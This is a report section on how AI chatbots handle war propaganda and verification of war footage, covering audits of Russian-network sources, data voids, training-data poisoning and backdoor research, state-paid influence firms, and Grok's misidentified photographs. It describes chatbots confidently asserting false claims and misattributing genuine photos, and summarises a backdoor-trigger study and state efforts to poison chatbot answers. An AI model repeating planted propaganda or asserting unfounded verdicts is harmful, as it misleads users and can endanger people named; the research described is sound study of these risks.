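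A few weeks later, researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2). They asked each chatbot every question four times from each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) contained Pravda links.

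| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | Based on false claims spread by Pravda | 5 of NewsGuard's, 5 based on particular Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
| Answers repeating the false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Full list of questions published | No | Yes |

Alyukov and colleagues blame part of the difference on NewsGuard's choice of obscure claims, such as one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spent €14.2 million of Western military aid on a mountain retreat that Hitler used. But their own test included five NewsGuard questions, including the one about Zelensky, which produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five questions, the rate of false answers to them would have been only 13%.

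The phrasing of a prompt may matter more than its subject. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no", then explain and list its sources. Besides plain questions, NewsGuard's audits use leading questions and requests in which the tester poses as a user who wants to spread the claim. A chatbot that answers "no" when asked whether Zelensky bought the retreat might still write an article about the purchase if told to.

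The studies also coded answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim, so one that described "conflicting reports" did not count. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published figures do have a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders cannot check how it classified answers without its full questions and coding rules. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. In the month of the audit, NewsGuard (2025) launched a service to protect AI companies' models from foreign influence operations.

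Timing may also have helped the chatbots in the second test. Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions on 22 April, after NewsGuard had published its report and other outlets had covered it. A search about Zelensky's supposed purchase could therefore have found a debunking that did not exist a few months earlier.

Both teams picked claims they already knew to be false, and most people ask about other things, so neither percentage measures how likely an ordinary user is to get a false answer about Ukraine.

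### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda links came from data voids and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. If grooming had worked, they would expect Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. But there were none in the 96 answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. There were 14 in the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in the 160 answers about particular Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Newspapers have written a lot about NATO in Ukraine but almost nothing about the laboratory story, so a search for that story finds Pravda.

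Most chatbots handled the links with some care. Four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds either warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a fabricated story the same standing as a denial. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

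The two explanations are compatible, because grooming would most easily succeed in a data void. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but bulk copying will fill many voids even if nobody plans it, and the effect on someone who asks about laboratories in Armenia is the same.

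The study also can't rule out grooming through training. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link, including all 14 from Gemini, which never linked to Pravda. These answers may have come from other websites or from training text, or the chatbots may have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think fabrication is unlikely, since they found no made-up links and several chatbots gave the same false answers, but they did not test for it. They also asked only 13 questions, all in English and all on one day, and they describe the work as preliminary.

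GDI's study is newer and supports the view that data voids matter a great deal. GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. On these subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures overstate the problem, because GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if it goes on to reject it. On Volnoye, for instance, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, which is about as good an answer as the evidence allowed. The share of repeated claims that the models presented as true is more worrying, at 28% for Claude and 48% for Mistral. That is roughly a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's, far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found with older models and a broader set of questions.

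### What chatbots cite

Chatbots may cite better-known Russian outlets more often than the Pravda network, which gets most of the attention. In October 2025, ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions about the war in Ukraine in five European languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited at least one source that ISD attributes to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network.

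The wording of the question had a large effect. Neutral questions produced Russian state-attributed sources 11% of the time and biased ones 18%. Questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian position, such as a request from a user posing as a journalist who wanted a list of Ukrainian war crimes, produced them 24% of the time. This makes it more plausible that phrasing explains part of the gap between the results of NewsGuard and of Alyukov and colleagues.

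A citation is weaker evidence of harm than a false answer. Someone who asks why peace talks have stalled may need to know what the Russian government says about them, and the foreign ministry's website is the best source for that. Some users also ask for propaganda outlets by name. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions, and three gave full summaries with links and quotes (Poukhli, 2026, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*).

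Citing an organisation that disguises itself is harder to defend. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and put them to models from five companies in English, German and French. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) gives the results from July 2026. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% they rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

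One of the claims was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited an article by the foundation as evidence for it. Few newspapers would think to investigate such a story, so there is little coverage of it besides the foundation's.

*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by one of the Demos researchers, adds that the 3,000 answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, on a group of sites that support one another, so one source can look like many. Of the foundation's pages that the researchers audited, 98% let AI crawlers take unlimited text. Many newspapers block those crawlers, so some of the voids that chatbots encounter may not exist for human readers.

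The Demos test is weaker evidence about the chatbots most people use. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini had been available only to developers and was already retired. Mistral said Demos had tested a raw model without the reasoning and checks in its finished product. Two of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, were small and well behind the leading models by July 2026, although Miller calls all five "frontier" models.

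### Propaganda in the training text

What a model has absorbed in training is harder to measure because developers rarely publish their training text. DFRLab searched Common Crawl and found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share, since a single monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items, but it could matter for subjects with few other sources.

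DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised particular articles. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. With a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But being in the archive did not guarantee that the model would reproduce a text. The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

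The test could not cover Pravda itself, because Llama's training text ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. A model that has memorised an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true. It may be able to recite RT's text but still answer, when asked, that the laboratories story is false.

DFRLab warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise even a large model, citing a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. That study trained models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Because the phrase was made up, no other training text competed with the malicious documents, whereas propaganda about Ukraine has to compete with everything else written about the war. A more relevant experiment, by Waight and colleagues, found that text from Chinese state media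 can shift a model's answers.

An Estonian benchmark from June 2026 tests the effect of training more directly by giving models no web search. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes questions in English, Estonian and Russian, some neutral, some with a false Russian premise and some meant to elicit disinformation. Recent Claude models took six of the top ten places, and Opus 4.7 came first. The gap between models suggests that developers have considerable control over how far their models accept propaganda, regardless of what is on the web.

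### Are chatbots getting better?

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of these audits, put 28 questions about the war in Ukraine to the October 2023 versions of Google Bard, Bing Chat and Perplexity, four times each. Three experts in Russian disinformation had set the correct answers. Bard's answers fully matched theirs 73% of the time, Perplexity's 64% and Bing Chat's 56%. The chatbots' figures for Russian soldiers killed ranged from 34,000 to 300,000.

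Kremlin-affiliated sources made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references, so most of its errors can't have come from citing them. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that a model may instead take a false claim from a Reuters article that debunks it, repeat the claim without the debunking, and cite Reuters as the source.

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news generally, not just those about wars. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to a NewsGuard text quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so the end of refusals explains roughly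 half of the increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also mentions the spread of web search, which made chatbots more useful but exposed them to more bad sources.

In January 2026 the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each of these audits uses few claims, only ten in January, so a few unusually easy or hard ones can change the result.

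In the most encouraging test, in August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot spotted this falsehood.

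These results are consistent with GDI's much worse ones from the autumn. An attack on one of Ukraine's most famous buildings attracts reporters, and a search will find their work. There is no similar reporting on Volnoye. Current chatbots seem good at rejecting propaganda when reliable reporting exists but still unreliable when it doesn't.

### Other states and hired firms

Russia is the most studied case, but *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also describes chatbots repeating falsehoods that China and Iran had planted. Glassbridge's articles mostly failed to reach Common Crawl, but the press releases on its sites loaded normally. DFRLab got Llama to reproduce, almost word for word, a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War.

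Governments can also pay firms to try to influence chatbot answers. In 2025 Israel reportedly hired an American firm, Clock Tower X, partly to do this. The contract became public because US law requires firms to disclose work for foreign governments. The disclosure is evidence of what Israel wanted to buy, but no one has publicly measured whether any chatbot's answers changed.

Such work resembles generative engine optimisation, an ordinary commercial service in which companies arrange a client's web content so that chatbots will find and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 firms offering this service. Miller told Nilsson-Julien that, in its research, Demos does not accuse these firms of working for states, but that states could easily use the same methods.

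Bloomberg News reviewed leaked internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026). The documents describe plans for networks of fake reference sites, some in the style of Wikipedia, aimed at search engines and chatbots. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* says the goal is to "create an alternative information ecosystem". Fake encyclopedias might fill data voids better than Pravda's news sites do, because people ask chatbots many encyclopedia-style questions. But contractors also write plans to win business, and Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

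### Keeping propaganda out

The most direct remedy is a list of sites that a chatbot's search must ignore. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Perhaps other sites had copied the same claims, as the Azerbaijani site copied RT.

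Developers can also filter the training text. Tilde, a Latvian company, removed propaganda domains from the data for TildeOpen, its open model for European languages. DFRLab recommends this approach, especially for smaller developers that rely on public archives. Filtering has to happen before training, whereas a company can change a search list at any time. It can also go too far, since Makhortykh and colleagues note that a model will have trouble producing a useful answer about a false claim that never appeared in its training data. The Russian-tuned model in Kamińska and Klynina's study seemed to benefit from training on plenty of text that argued against the Kremlin.

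ISD suggests that AI companies build a shared list of state-attributed sources and either block or label them. Its definition includes official government channels, openly state-controlled media and outlets with hidden links to a state. Blocking the official channels would leave a chatbot less able to report what a government at war is saying. Identifying hidden links requires a judgement about evidence, and the people best placed to make it may have a stake in the war. For example, DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes Ukrainian government lists of Kremlin-linked media. These may well be accurate, but a developer that adopted them would let one belligerent decide which of the other's sources its chatbot can use. An even-handed rule against covert state propaganda would also have to cover any undisclosed websites that a firm built for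 Israel.

Labelling avoids some of these problems, because a chatbot can cite TASS for what the Russian defence ministry announced and add that nobody else has confirmed it. Alyukov and colleagues also propose that search engines warn both users and chatbots when a query hits a data void. They also suggest paying for more journalism on neglected subjects. That would help with the story about laboratories in Armenia, because a reporter could investigate it once and the article would stay online. It would help less with a front-line village that reporters may not be able to reach for weeks.

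## Chatbots asked to verify war footage

X users can reply "@grok is this true?" to a video of a burning building and get a public answer within minutes. X made this free in March 2025, and the question was the most common message to Grok over the next six months, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. People make more of these requests during war. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, from a daily average of 1.27 million. Five days later, Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok.

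### What Grok has to go on

Tagging Grok sends it the user's question, the text of the post and usually the attached picture. Another part of the system divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into numbers, which the language model processes along with the words. The model can then describe the picture, often well. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) that chatbots are good at recognising things like the building styles and cars typical of a place. Video is harder, because models usually work from a sample of still frames and can miss motion and sound.

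A good description of a picture doesn't establish when or where someone took it. A human investigator would run a reverse image search, which compares the picture itself with a huge index of others, or match the buildings to satellite images. Grok seems to rely more on resemblance and text. When RTÉ asked Grok how it verifies images, its answer listed pattern recognition from training data, cross-references, visual flaws and live searches of posts on X. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one fits the errors journalists have documented.

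Grok also guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question, according to Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, interviewed Mahadevan for *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*.

Accurate news reports can lead Grok to confirm a fake video. In June 2025, soon after Iran fired missiles at Israel, users asked Grok about an AI-made video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* found that Grok repeatedly answered that the video appeared real, based on accurate reports of the attack from outlets such as CBS News and CNN. Those reports were good evidence that missiles had hit the city, but hardly evidence that the video was genuine. People tend to fake footage of attacks that are already in the news,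 so such reports would be easy to find whether the video was genuine or fake.

### The airport video

DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025, as the war between Israel and Iran began. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to help identify nearly 130,000 posts about the war. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification, including questions about whether a video was old or AI-made.

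The researchers looked most closely at replies about an AI-made video of a wrecked airport, which the uploader presented as Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. The video had more than 6.8 million views. The uploader challenged others to check it with Grok and tagged the chatbot himself. Grok replied that the video was probably fabricated, but users kept tagging it, 353 times in all, and it replied 312 times.

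Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at the Tel Aviv airport. About 3% more also accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. The answer a user got depended largely on chance, and Grok sometimes posted contradictory answers within the same minute. Some replies attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on the same airport on 4 May. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and a few claimed that lettering in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only lettering was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

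The note was visible by 2.39 pm Eastern time, and Grok cited it in a reply one minute later. It went on to cite the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Grok could now repeat a judgement that people had already made instead of producing its own, but some later replies still called the video real.

Euronews (2025) found three other widely shared AI-made videos from the same war that Grok had called authentic. But DFRLab also found that Grok was consistently cautious about a post, seen over four million times, claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok said it could not verify the claim, which was a recycled April Fool's joke. The claim came with no picture of a plausible event that Grok could match to the news.

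### Real photographs assigned to other wars

Grok has also made the opposite error, treating new, genuine photographs as old ones from another country. On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana, a photographer for the Associated Press (AP), took a picture of a girl begging for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. When users asked about it, Grok replied that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the picture to AP with a reverse image search. By then, many users were citing Grok's answer to dismiss the photograph as misinformation, and some were using the answer to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

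Grok's answers included details that made them sound researched. One gave an exact date in 2014 and credited a Reuters photographer by name, according to AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. Grok posted an apology on 28 July after other users objected, but later repeated the error.

Two similar cases followed within days. US senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a malnourished child with his mother, and Grok dated them to 2016 and placed them in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen. AP had taken them that July in Gaza's Shati refugee camp. On 2 August, AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, whose weight had fallen from 25 to 9 kilograms during the war. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni girl photographed in 2018. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, had posted the picture, and other users accused him of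 spreading disinformation (Orsini and Mahieddine, *Grok, is that Gaza?*, 2025).

Grok most likely matched the new pictures to famous older ones. News organisations had published many captioned photographs of hungry children in Yemen and of Yazidis fleeing Sinjar, which a model could learn from, but it couldn't have learned from a photograph taken the previous week. Louis de Diesbach, who studies the ethics of technology, told Orsini and Mahieddine that Grok's biases closely match Musk's ideology. That may be true of its answers on other subjects, but politics is a weak explanation for this error because Le Chat, a chatbot that Mistral trains partly on AFP's own articles, also placed the photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen.

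Correcting Grok in a conversation has little lasting effect, because the correction doesn't change the model's parameters. When the next person asks in a new conversation, Grok may well give the same wrong answer. It did so with the photograph of Mariam Dawwas the day after acknowledging the mistake.

Grok made this kind of error again in 2026. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) found that, within about a day, Grok gave three different locations for one video of the bombed school in Minab: Peshawar in 2014, Kabul in 2021 and, correctly, Minab. One reply favoured Kabul on the grounds that the only reports of a strike in Iran came from Iranian state media. When there is little reporting on a new attack, an older attack with plenty of coverage can look like the better match.

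Another genuine video showed fire running along drainage canals beside a Tehran street after Israeli strikes. Grok identified it as footage of a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users sent it real footage of that wildfire for comparison, and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to revise its answer in line with a Community Note. News reports of strikes on Tehran's oil depots were accurate, but according to RTÉ, Grok said it had checked them and kept to its answer because none described this exact scene.

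### India, Pakistan and the 2026 Iran war

*When AI gets it wrong* (Dheeshma, 2025) reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, users sent many verification requests to Grok and to the reply bot of Perplexity, an AI search company. Grok identified old footage from the airport in Khartoum, Sudan, as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. It also said a burning building in Nepal probably showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. Both errors are described in *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, an AFP report published by The Sun Malaysia.

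A deepfake from the same week showed the head of the Pakistani military's media wing admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Farid confirmed to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM that it was fake, but Grok had replied that there was no evidence of AI generation. Chandra also describes a photograph of a woman with a filmmaker, an actor and a journalist. Grok wrongly identified the woman as a YouTuber arrested on suspicion of spying for Pakistan. An error like that could put a private person in danger.

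On 8 March 2026, a Turkish-language account posted a video of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station and claimed it showed a burning building in Tel Aviv. Grok's answer supported the claim, describing the scene as "consistent with reports of Iranian missile debris impacts". Grok later identified the video as a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv, which was also wrong.

The language of the question can also matter. Factnameh describes a video of missiles falling in a regular pattern like rain, with no sound when they hit, both signs of AI generation. When users asked in English, Grok identified it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza rather than Iran. Factnameh also reports inconsistent answers in Persian and English, though its detailed example compares English and Arabic. The language could affect both what Grok searches for and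 which war it assumes is the context, but one video isn't enough to distinguish this from the random variation that DFRLab found within one minute.

Mahadevan recommends asking chatbots only about what is visible, such as what any lettering says or which parts are too blurred to identify. This is safer than asking whether a video is real, but chatbots can still misread what is visible. In one AI-generated image from 2026, a missile carried the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims", which Grok read as "Death to Israel".

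Grok also produced some of the material that people needed to check. RTÉ reports that investigators who use public sources found it generating images of destruction during the war.

### How often Grok is right

Fact-checkers publish the errors they find, so cases like these can't show how often Grok is wrong. The largest study of Grok's use is by Thomas Renault and colleagues, who titled an early version *@Grok Is This True?*. The newest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) report its results in *Fact-check?*.

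Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok-3, the version then in use, agreed with a fact-checker's verdict 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Grok's result is therefore much better than 57.9% suggests by itself.

The agreement rate doesn't show that Grok was as reliable as a professional, because all disagreements count equally. Two fact-checkers may disagree about whether an exaggerated claim is false or merely misleading. Grok may handle those cases reasonably but occasionally put a photograph in the wrong country, a mistake that a professional using reverse image search would rarely make. The requests were also mainly about politics, economics and current events in general, and xAI has since replaced Grok-3.

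In the earlier version of the study, Grok's reply bot on X and Perplexity's bot gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The versions of Grok that developers use directly agreed with fact-checkers more often than the reply bot did, so the reply bot's results may understate what xAI's models could do at the time.

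To study what people doubt, Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of the replies in January and February 2026 that asked Grok for a fact-check in one of a few standard phrases, such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and judged 51.4% of those true. For posts about war and geopolitics, the share was 50.8%.

These percentages show how often Grok answered "true" and don't measure its accuracy. They do make it unlikely that Grok agrees with every post or debunks every post. Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement is modest evidence that Grok's verdicts were correct, because two models that search the same web can make the same mistake.

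If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that people question are accurate, and confirming them would be useful. Community Notes can't do this, because X displays a note only if it calls the post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. Of the 29,294 questioned posts, 3.3% had a visible note, as did 3.0% of those about war and geopolitics. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while a visible note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

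Most of these posts had no visible check other than Grok's answer. This is the best argument for having such a bot, but it applies mainly to written claims. Wack and Warren classified about 90% of the answers as dealing with a stated fact and only 5% as dealing with whether an image or video was authentic. The true share of questions about images and videos is probably higher, since the sample left out replies that asked "is this real?", which is a natural way to ask about a video. Still, good average performance on claims about the economy or a politician's record is weak evidence that Grok can verify a silent clip of falling missiles.

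Users could not easily check most of the answers either. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

### Who asks and who sees the answer

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the fighting between India and Pakistan. Most people who tagged Grok were casual users; 76.8% asked only one question, and 1.46% asked five or more. Verification accounted for 17.8% of requests and general questions for 36.6%. War came up in 9.5% of the exchanges. Just under half of the requests were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic.

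In the United States, the choice of chatbot also differs by party. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats.

Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply in their sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. They conclude that Grok works more like a private source of information than a public correction, even though its answers are public.

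This should temper claims that Grok's mistakes mislead millions, but the median is a poor guide to the worst cases. The false answer about the girl at the community kitchen did harm because people repeated it in other threads and cited it as proof. The original reply's view count wouldn't include people who saw only a screenshot or another user's summary. Grok can also answer hundreds of people under one popular video, as it did with the airport video, and some readers will look only at the answer that suits them.

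Fewer people may also have access to Grok now than in either study. Wack and Warren note that X currently limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, as it presumably is in the first hours of a war.

### When a fact-check already exists

Grok does better when people have already done the checking and it can find their work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a small Persian-language fact-checking newsroom that ASL19 publishes. Grok mentioned it three times on 27 February 2026, 147 times the next day, when the war began, and 214 times on 1 March. By 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in those weeks, and had traced key footage of the Minab strike to the school. It could hardly have answered so many people in so many languages by itself.

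The count doesn't measure Grok's overall accuracy, because ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh. Almost two-thirds of those mentions came on the first two days of the war, when Grok's replies to other users also attributed the Minab footage to Pakistan or Afghanistan. The count of 560 is also tiny compared with the 1.8 million mentions of Grok on the first day alone, though most of those had nothing to do with Iran.

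The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether its articles changed chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters questioned several chatbots just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Several models corrected themselves, often citing the new article. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of an aeroplane window rejected it the second time. But Grok continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

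Publishing a fact-check therefore helps only if the chatbot retrieves it and connects it to the right picture. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had already rated. Web search improved the models' performance only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models summaries of those articles improved it far more. Some fact-checkers make retrieval harder by blocking AI crawlers. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked them and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

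Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, one of its best sources. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok launched on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Indicator reports that in the three months after the launch, volunteers requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Something else could have caused the shortfall, and AI programs now write some of the notes. But if people turn to Grok instead of writing notes, it will have fewer human judgements to cite when fake war footage spreads.

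### Other chatbots

Grok gets the most attention because its answers are public, while researchers can't collect people's private conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini. Full Fact's test of Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini allows a rough comparison. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. The published list includes 33 claims that at least one chatbot got wrong before Full Fact's articles appeared. Grok was wrong on 23 of them, ChatGPT on nine, and at least one of the three Geminis on 21. Gemini's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because three models have more chances to make an error than one. Full Fact also doesn't say how many claims it tested, so readers can't calculate error rates from these numbers.

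Several of the errors concerned war:

- Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake photograph of a funeral for Iranian children.
- ChatGPT identified a clip from a video game as Israeli missile defence, and a scene from an Egyptian television series as real footage of an Israeli soldier.
- ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. Its answer named an Israeli broadcaster, a street and a date in October 2024.
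- Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after the fact-check.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used developer interfaces, which differ from the ordinary ChatGPT experience. It also said the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so ChatGPT may not always have had the footage to examine. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had published its articles by then, so the retest doesn't show what Gemini would have answered on the first day.

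Data voids can also affect requests to verify written claims. During the June 2025 war, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six repeated this false claim as fact, six days after the first version of it appeared online. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also said it was true.

NPR sent several chatbots images linked to the war between Israel and Iran. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that one image was not from the war, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Claude answered that it could not authenticate the material.

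Current models vary widely in how readily they guess, which matters a great deal when they are asked to verify footage. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), from the same firm, gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differ from overall error rates, which also depend on how much a model knows. The test covers factual knowledge, not photographs, so a low rate is only an indirect reason to expect caution about a video from Tehran.

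Declining to verify footage can also fail users. "I can't authenticate this" may be the best answer available when a video is an hour old and nobody has established where it was filmed. It would have been a poor answer to someone asking about the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, because AFP knew the photographer, date and city.

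## What image and video generators show when asked for a war

A prompt for a "Palestinian boy" doesn't specify his clothes, surroundings or activity, so an image generator fills these in from training pictures with similar captions. Those pictures are a skewed sample of life. News photographers go to a place when something terrible happens there, and their captions give people's nationality when it matters to the story. A photograph of a boy in Gaza doing his homework is less likely to be online, and a relative who posted one probably didn't caption it "Palestinian boy". Editors then choose among the news photographs. *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war* (Laba, Roman and Parmelee, 2025) cites a comparison of news photographs from the war in Ukraine. Rubble formed the backdrop in 42% of the photographs in *The Guardian* and 33% in *The New York Times*,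 but 14% in a Ukrainian outlet and 2% in a Russian one. A generator's images of a Ukrainian city at war therefore depend on which outlets' photographs it was trained on.

Many diffusion systems also exaggerate what they have learned. At each step the program predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

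Engineers set the guidance weight w above 1, often around 7 in Stable Diffusion, because the pictures then match their prompts more closely. But a higher weight also exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures with a given caption from pictures in general. If churches are somewhat more common in pictures captioned "Russia" than in others, they may be much more common in generated pictures of Russia.

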